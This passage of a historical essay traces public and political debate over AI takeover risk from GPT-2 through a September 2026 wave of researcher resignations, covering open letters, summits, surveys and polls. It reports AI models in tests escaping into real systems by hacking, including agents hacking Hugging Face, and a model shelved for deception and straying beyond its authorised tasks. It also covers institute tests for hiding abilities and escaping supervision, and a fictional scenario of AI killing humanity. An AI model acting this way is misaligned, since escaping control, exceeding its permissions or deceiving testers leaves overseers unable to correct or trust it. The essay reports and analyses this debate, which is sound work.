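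OpenAI's language models revived public attention to takeover risk only briefly. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that continues any text it receives, mainly for fear that people would use it to produce fake news. GPT-3 followed in 2020. It could translate, add numbers and write essays or poems without separate training for each, and Burden and colleagues describe models of this kind as the first to approach a general-purpose system. Editors at the *Guardian* instructed GPT-3 to write an essay assuring readers that robots come in peace, and the newspaper published it.

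GPT-3 made human-level AI seem closer to people who worked on AI risk. Most people couldn't try it, because OpenAI gave access mainly to approved developers. The larger public controversy about language models at the time came in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google after a dispute about a paper that criticised such models for bias, energy use and producing fluent text without understanding it.

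In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a rival laboratory whose stated purpose was safety. OpenAI kept developing the method from the backflip experiment. By January 2022 it had used people's choices between answers to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, and that November it released a chatbot trained the same way on a free public website.

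## The 2023 letters, the Bletchley summit and the reversal of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. By one widely repeated estimate, it had 100 million users within two months. Anyone with a web browser could try it, whereas readers of *Life* in 1970 had to rely on a journalist's account of what a machine could do. In February 2023 Microsoft added a related model to its search engine, Bing, and a *New York Times* columnist published a long conversation in which the chatbot told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March.

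### The call for a six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, which newspapers reported a week later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

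The institute had left superintelligence out of its 2015 letter. In its 2023 letter, it asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. But it also asked about propaganda and the automation of jobs, so people could sign for different reasons.

The signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had advised on the text, also signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. The institute's website shows 31,810 signatures, though some accounts from 2023 give more than 50,000. A few of the earliest signatures were false because the letter had leaked and pranksters had added other people's names.

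Fortune (2023) noted on the first day that the letter asked for a "verifiable" pause without saying how anyone would verify it. Two days later the institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which suggested limiting the computation used to train a model. The institute also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but it conceded that agreeing on the new rules would take longer than that too, which made the pause too short for its stated purpose.

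For *Why They're Worried*, an MIT course paper, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signers of the pause letter and got answers from 37, including 21 interviews. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and most didn't accept the apocalyptic scenario. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, had signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, and some thought the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious. The sample is small and limited to people willing to talk to students, but it is enough to show that the signatures are no better a measure of fear of takeover than those of 2015 were.

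Critics objected to the letter for different reasons, which Meyer (2023) sorted the next day in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*. Some said that companies with billions of dollars at stake would never stop, or that China wouldn't. Andrew Ng called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because only governments could enforce it, and he didn't want them halting technologies they didn't understand. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that a pause would do nothing about misinformation, the unpaid use of artists' work or leaks of personal data. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be prepared to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre.

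The letter's first footnote cites as support the paper on language models that had led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru and three co-authors replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute she had since founded. They wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with it. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

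No laboratory paused, but in September the institute claimed in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It listed a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and meetings at the White House. These all came after the letter, but also after ChatGPT, and the European law had been in preparation since 2021. The letter probably had more effect on which questions politicians asked about AI than on whether they asked any.

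### Hinton's resignation and a one-sentence statement

On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, 75, had left Google. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks that underlies nearly all of the new systems. Hinton said he had resigned so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He had once expected machines cleverer than people to be at least thirty to fifty years away, but he no longer thought so.

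Hinton had changed his mind because he now suspected that digital networks learn in a better way than brains, which he had spent decades trying to make computers imitate. A thousand copies of the same network can each train on different material, then combine the changes to their connections so that every copy gains what all of them have learned, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words.

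This argument is about ability, and a machine that knows a great deal might not try to take over. To explain why it might, Hinton relied on a version of Steve Omohundro's theory of AI drives, in which a machine seeks control because control helps with almost any goal. The reasoning was fifteen years old, but few people could dismiss Hinton as someone who didn't understand neural networks.

Politicians found the idea hard to take literally. At a US Senate hearing on 16 May, Richard Blumenthal read Sam Altman his own 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. After another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He also proposed a government agency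 that would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences. In July, Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei testified before the same subcommittee. Amodei focused on the risk that AI would soon help people make biological weapons, a danger that doesn't involve loss of control.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had proposed limiting it to a single sentence so that people who disagreed on other questions could sign. The statement made no other demand and didn't explain how extinction might happen.

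Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than a hundred professors of AI signed the one-sentence statement. So did Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel that wanted to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Kurzweil also signed, as did Martin Rees, who had once placed him and Vinge on the visionary fringe.

LeCun did not sign, and in June he told reporters that people who expected AI to take over the world were projecting human nature onto machines. That was a fair reply to stories about resentful robots, but Omohundro had designed his argument not to assume that machines had a human nature. Other critics asked why executives who believed in the danger kept building the systems. Gebru objected to hearing the warning from people who had put billions of dollars into the companies, and some commentators thought the warning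 was a sales pitch.

The argument that machines could take over had hardly changed since 2014, but in 2023 the warning came from the people who had invented the method and the heads of the companies using it. They were warning about products already on sale, whereas Wiener, Good and Joy had warned about machines that other people might build one day. Governments had mostly ignored earlier warnings, but Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, reposted the statement and said his government was looking at it very carefully.

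### Bletchley Park, the executive order and two institutes

Sunak announced in June 2023 that Britain would hold the first international summit on AI safety. It took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing, Good and Michie had worked during the war. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not. They attributed the risk partly to problems of controlling the models and aligning them with human intent. Governments had never before jointly acknowledged this danger, but the signatories promised only to study it and meet again.

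On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. The summit also commissioned an international scientific report on the risks, led by Bengio. More than a hundred trade unions, charities and campaigners had called the event a missed opportunity because it included companies but left out the workers and communities that AI was already affecting.

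President Joe Biden had signed his executive order on AI two days before the summit. Its firmest rule used a 1950 defence law to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and to hand over their safety test results. GPT-4's training had used about a fifth of that computation, by outside estimates. The order didn't require a licence and gave officials no power to stop a release. Most of its more than one hundred pages dealt with other subjects, such as privacy, civil rights, fraud and visas for skilled workers.

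Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had given £100 million in April. It recruited from the leading laboratories, and had more than a hundred technical staff by 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and began with about $10 million from Congress. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training by human comparison, became its head of AI safety in April 2024.

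Both institutes tested models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that a system could act on its own against its developers' wishes. Their results could embarrass a company, but neither institute could demand access to a model or block its release. In April 2024 the news site *Politico* reported that most of the big laboratories still hadn't let the British institute test models before launch. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute that August, and the two institutes jointly tested a new model from each company before the end of the year.

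### What AI researchers said when asked

Several hundred prominent people signed the one-sentence statement, but it didn't measure what ordinary AI researchers believed. The best evidence on that comes from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to everyone who had published at two machine-learning conferences in 2015. It asked respondents to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". A second survey in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, repeated the question and added others about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024)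 describes a third, from October 2023, which went to researchers who had published in any of six venues and paid respondents $50. The median answers changed little between surveys.

| Survey | Responses (response rate) | "Extremely bad" outcome | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | The same, through inability to control AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 5% | Not asked | Not asked |
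| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The question in the last column is the closest to machine takeover. Respondents estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 661 people answered, and 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. The mean was 19%, much higher than the median, because a minority gave very high probabilities.

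The answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so its probability can't be higher than the total, yet its median was twice as high. Different researchers answered the two questions, but they were assigned at random, and the same gap had appeared in 2022. The wording probably explains the gap, because naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine.

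Wording affected the dates even more. The combined forecast in 2023 gave even odds that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but it didn't give even odds for every *occupation* until 2116. In a different study, which Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI, and their answers were almost a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events and their odds. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but a "5%" from someone who has never thought about the matter may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

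Critics of the surveys have more often complained that worried people were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the figure, but the 15% who answered may still have differed from the rest in other ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that such surveys over-represent people optimistic about what AI can achieve.

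Other surveys found lower probabilities. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, cites another team's 2019 survey, in which machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. In 2022 a group of AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%. The 2022 questions covered only extinction and set a deadline, both of which should lower the estimates.

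In both Michie's 1972 poll and Grace's 2023 poll, a large share of AI researchers took takeover risk seriously, but the results aren't comparable enough to tell whether that share has grown. About half of those who answered Michie's takeover question called the risk "negligible", a term the poll gave no fixed meaning. About half of the researchers in 2023 gave loss of control less than a 10% chance. Michie asked about "take-over", while Grace asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, which is a worse outcome than some takeovers. The samples also differ, since Grace's team wrote to every author it could find.

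The comparison between 2022 and 2023 is much more reliable, because the questions were the same and the researchers from the original two conferences answered like the others. In those fourteen months, the expected date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median risk of extinction or disempowerment did not change, and the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. So the wave of attention in 2023 doesn't seem to have persuaded researchers that AI was more dangerous. Opinion had shifted more during the lull between 2016 and 2022, when the median chance of an "extremely good" outcome halved from 20% to 10%, and the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 68%.

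Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that its results were "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) posed the same question to 241 AI models, but still used the 2023 survey for the human answers.

### The charge of distraction

Gebru and her co-authors thought the extinction warnings were not only false but harmful. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* similarly argued that talk of doomsday was drawing attention away from the harm AI was already doing to people. Kapoor and Narayanan had made the same criticism of the pause letter.

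The charge has two parts. The first is that attention to superintelligence takes time away from problems such as biased hiring programs, because newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures pass few laws on any subject. The second is that people discussing what a machine might decide to do may overlook the responsibility of the company that built it, trained it on other people's work and sold it to a police force. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, took up the complaint in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit. She asked whether it wasn't existential for an elderly man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

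The Future of Life Institute replied that it worried about both kinds of harm and had supported laws against both. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that attention is scarce, because people still have limited time to divide between the two.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the charge that existential warnings distract people from other AI risks in their 2025 study of headlines, mentioned at the start. In three preregistered online experiments in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned people to read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, as a source of immediate harm or as a benefit, and then asked how concerned they were about various risks. People who had just read the existential warnings were no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

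This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry and existential risk uses it up. The 2023 researchers' survey that produced the extinction figures is also consistent with this evidence. More respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about false information such as deepfakes (86%) than about any other scenario.

But it is easy to say that you are concerned, and the experiments didn't make anyone choose between problems. Reading a few headlines is also different from reading them every week for a year. Most importantly, Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public, while the critics were worried about editors, lawmakers and research funders. The evidence about those groups is only circumstantial. Biden's order and the European law covered discrimination as well as catastrophe, which suggests that politicians could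 deal with both in one text, but the guest list at Bletchley suggests that they didn't always try to address both.

### The reversal

The political mood began to change within weeks of Bletchley. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The two outside directors most closely associated with concern about AI risk lost their seats. The board had never said that safety was the reason, but many people in the industry concluded from the episode that directors worried about AI risk could harm a company. Investors such as Marc Andreessen were arguing that slowing AI down would cause deaths. Anthis and colleagues interviewed AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and identified whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of the three main debates about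 the technology.

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Their developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely and hire outside auditors. The state could sue if a developer's failure led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Ng and the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi opposed it. After some amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

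Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that regulating only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because a smaller model might be just as dangerous in a sensitive use. Size is a crude measure of danger, which is a reason to regulate more models, but after the veto California regulated none in this way.

Donald Trump repealed Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new one directing officials to remove obstacles to American dominance in AI. The requirement to report large training runs ended before producing anything public.

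The next big summit, which France named the AI Action Summit, opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Most of the programme was about investment, jobs and access to the technology. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and spoke about opportunity instead. About sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text didn't deal seriously enough with national security, and Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. The leaders gave little attention to Bengio's scientific report, which had come out twelve days before the summit and included a section on loss of control.

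On 14 February Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had for too long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

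In the reversal, politicians dropped work on bias first, while work on catastrophic misuse survived because it could pass as national security. Critics who had feared that attention to extinction would crowd out bias might have expected the reversal to help their cause. Its failure to do so suggests that the two groups of campaigners had more to lose together than to gain from each other's defeat, but it doesn't vindicate the critics. The politicians had their own reasons for dropping bias and showed no sign of being distracted by superintelligence.

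Britain's renamed institute continued to study takeover risk, including whether models could copy themselves, hide their abilities in tests or escape supervision. In July 2025 it joined foreign governments and companies in launching a £15 million fund for alignment research. The American centre kept its voluntary agreements with the laboratories and its tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 also gave it a part in research on how to control and interpret AI systems, though the plan did not call this work safety. The centre began assessing foreign models as well, and reported that autumn that attackers could hijack software agents built on China's DeepSeek models far more easily than those built on American ones.

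Binding rules also returned under other names. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its guidance lists loss of control among them. On 29 September, exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, but it has no audit or shutdown requirements. The catastrophes developers must plan for include a model evading its developer's control.

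## From AI 2027 to the resignations of September 2026

In 2025, while governments were dropping the word "safety" from the names of their institutes, several groups tried to bring machine takeover back to public attention. On 3 April the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of an intelligence explosion like the one Good described. In the story, a fictional company uses AI to do AI research. At first the AI makes the company's progress 50% faster. By the autumn of 2027 progress is about fifty times as fast as it would be without AI, or roughly a year's progress every week.

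The company's researchers then find signs that their newest system has goals of its own, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company continues with the system because it fears China, and by 2030 the machines have killed almost everyone. In the other, it returns to a system whose reasoning people can read, and a small committee keeps control.

That June, the pseudonymous critic titotal criticized the forecasts behind the story. One version measured AI by the length of the tasks it could do, and assumed that each doubling of that length would take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into fifty months, so the curve rises without limit by a fixed date even if today's systems are very weak. Good had also assumed that the gains wouldn't shrink.

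The project said that almost a million people visited its website within weeks. J. D. Vance, who had dismissed AI safety in Paris, said in May that he had read the scenario.

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which made the *New York Times* bestseller list. They argued that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody chooses exactly what a system ends up wanting. They compared this to evolution, which favored people who ate energy-rich food, yet people invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Unlike evolution, developers can inspect a system and try again, but only while it is still weak enough to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a treaty barring anyone from owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. Michigan Public reported in *As AI advances, doomers warn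 the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025) that Soares was already saying time was running out.

The Future of Life Institute followed on 22 October with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The statement soon had more than 100,000 signatures, about three times the total on the institute's website for its 2023 pause letter.

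### Models that broke out of their tests

In the summer of 2026 the public got its first real example of AI systems getting loose, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that models they were testing had escaped into real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). The models escaped by hacking, though Vinge had expected a confined machine to talk its way out. A group of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Both companies paused some of their tests to add safeguards.

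The agents didn't gain lasting control of anything important, so this was far from a takeover, but it made one much easier to picture. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" the technology.

Anger at AI had also been growing for reasons unrelated to takeover. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll disagreed that it was "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate", and 77% were worried about electricity prices.

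### One week in September

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Some accounts give the date as the 9th, presumably because of time zones. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

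According to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the companies' safety work couldn't withstand competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake. He said researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He thought private companies shouldn't make that decision alone. He also compared his two employers in a passage that TechSpot reprints, writing that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them but believed nobody else would act responsibly.

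Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act on the goals their designers intend), replied that night, and his reply did much to spread the story. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his colleague Samuel Marks as saying that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Hubinger later clarified that he considered current models low-risk and was worried about AI that improves itself.

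Hubinger's 10% was a personal judgement with no calculation behind it. The median for loss of control in Grace's 2023 survey had also been 10%, but without his ten-year deadline. His figure was therefore more alarming, but people were startled because a manager at the company had said it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

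On Wednesday a television news segment about the resignation, carried by TPT, a public station in Minnesota, put the post's views at more than 70 million. That day Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that without better alignment he expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence. By Thursday afternoon the resignation post had passed 150 million views. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so Huamani's statement that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight overstates their reach. But the way X counts views probably doesn't explain why Coxon's post had about twenty-five times as many as Leike's.

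The story had also spread beyond the technology press. The country singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), the journalist Emily Forlini describes an arts reporter asking her in a group chat for "any thoughts on the impending AI apocalypse". Forlini thought Coxon's warning was the first about AI to go truly mainstream. Coxon gave his first long interview on Thursday to The Megyn Kelly Show, which has a largely conservative audience (*Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path*, 2026).

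On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable, as quoted by Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Amodei wanted independent auditors and international rules. He warned that swarms of AI agents might take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis said they agreed. None of the heads of the three leading laboratories had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

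The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also played down the danger of runaway AI and thought each company was responsible for making its own products safe.

The fear lasted beyond that week. On 28 September CNN published *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026). It begins with Molly Kinder, who was walking home after taking her children to elementary school when she read the warnings on her phone and stopped in the street.

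### Mathematics and a shelved model

OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, on the same Tuesday that Coxon resigned. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Coxon wrote that AI would soon "revolutionize any field overnight", and the news may have made that easier to believe. When Lichtenberg and Forlini tried to explain why his warning spread so widely, both pointed to data centres, and Forlini also pointed to jobs and the hacking of Hugging Face, but neither mentioned mathematics. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal protested that the race to solve famous problems was harming mathematics, which is a different worry from takeover.

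On 28 September, twenty days after the resignation, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The news came too late to have started the wave, but it added to the pressure on politicians. The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026) connected it with the White House lunch on 29 September.

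### What the public told pollsters

Pollsters have asked about AI ending humanity since at least 2015. Monmouth University asked Americans that year and again in 2023 how worried they were that machines with AI could "eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In October 2025, Yahoo and YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity.

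| Date | Pollster | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Monmouth | Very or somewhat worried | 44% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth | Very or somewhat worried | 55% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
| March 2025 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned | 37% |
| June 2025 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned | 43% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo and YouGov | Likely | 53% |

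YouGov's repeated question is the best guide to how opinion changed. Concern fell by nine points between the spring of 2023 and March 2025, by which time politicians had lost interest, then regained most of that by June. The October question was worded differently, so its result doesn't continue this series. Taken literally, it means more people thought AI likely to destroy humanity than had been even somewhat concerned about that four months earlier. Opinion may have moved, but the new wording probably explains more of the difference. Many respondents may also have used "likely" to mean something closer to "I can imagine it".

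Poll results on what to do about AI depend even more on the answer options. The Future of Life Institute released a survey of 2,000 American adults with its October 2025 statement. In it, 64% wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe and controllable, while only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute was campaigning for a ban, so its choice of options may have skewed the answers, but the wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

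Concern also rose in answers to broader questions. The Pew Research Center asks how people feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life". The share of Americans more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. The Megyn Kelly Show cited a 2026 NBC News poll in which 70% were more worried than excited and about two-thirds thought AI posed a high risk to society. Pew lets people answer that they are equally concerned and excited, so its figures are comparable with NBC's only if NBC did the same. People worried about their jobs or electricity bills would also count as worried in both polls. None of these polls included the same question about takeover just before and just after Coxon's post, so they can't show how many minds he changed.

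### The charge that doom sells

Some commentators had called the 2023 statement on extinction a sales pitch, and by September 2026 the companies' commercial stakes were much larger. Anthropic was weeks away from going public, at a valuation that Axios said could reach $2 trillion. Some people read Hubinger's post as a terrible public relations mistake, and others read it as "fear marketing".

The critics suspected AI companies of two motives. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful also tells investors that it is powerful, and a company that asks for regulation may be hoping for rules that established firms can afford and newcomers can't. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, developed the first idea in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). He wrote that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some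 work emails". He added that the advertising might be unintentional and that the risk might be real.

That concession makes Serazio's argument hard to refute but limits what it shows. If a warning can be both sincere and useful to the seller, its usefulness is not evidence that it is false. The argument is also more convincing about investors than about customers. Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular, and a company that wants its product in schools and offices has little reason to tell parents that it might kill their children.

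Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his (*Scoop*, 2026). That was a real financial loss, given what the company was about to be worth. But he had worked there for only four months, and he still had a financial interest in the industry because he owned OpenAI shares. Kokotajlo had risked more in 2024, when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Being willing to give up money in this way is good evidence that people mean what they say, though it can't show that they are right.

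The charge fits executives better, because they kept their shares and their jobs. Coxon wrote that many of them sounded calmer in public than in private, which is the opposite of what an advertiser would do. His is only one account, but Axios reporters who had talked to dozens of insiders over several months also found them "increasingly spooked". The writer Cal Newport took the warnings at face value and was angrier than the cynics. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he found Hubinger's reply more shocking than Coxon's resignation.

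Other critics complained that Coxon offered no evidence. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that Coxon had revealed no company secrets. This criticism is largely correct. News outlets called Coxon a whistleblower in headlines, but he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He was worried about what the company would do later because of the race. Forlini added that Coxon gave the public nothing to act on. That is less fair, because he had called for a coordinated slowdown and mentioned a temporary ban on improving AI models.

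### From an accord to auditors

On 29 September Trump had lunch with the heads of the AI companies at the White House and published a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signers, and notes that "super intelligence" was simply Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord provides for internal and external reviews of the technology. It is voluntary, although CBS News reported it under the headline *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Trump told reporters that the companies "have to self-police", and on the same day promised never to "stifle" the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

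Senator Bernie Sanders wanted much more. He had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and after the resignation he arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. A new movement, Team Human, began campaigning in the United States for an international agreement to slow AI down. AI Safety Newsletter (2026), which the Center for AI Safety publishes, reported that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, and that the November midterm elections favoured candidates who backed regulation. The Center itself campaigns for regulation, and candidates win elections for many reasons, so its report on the elections is weak evidence that voters were thinking about takeover.

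The argument among AI researchers became more personal. On 8 October Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He was answering people like Hubinger, who stay because they think their work makes a dangerous project safer. If all such employees left, the companies would find it harder to call themselves careful, but the remaining staff might be less careful.

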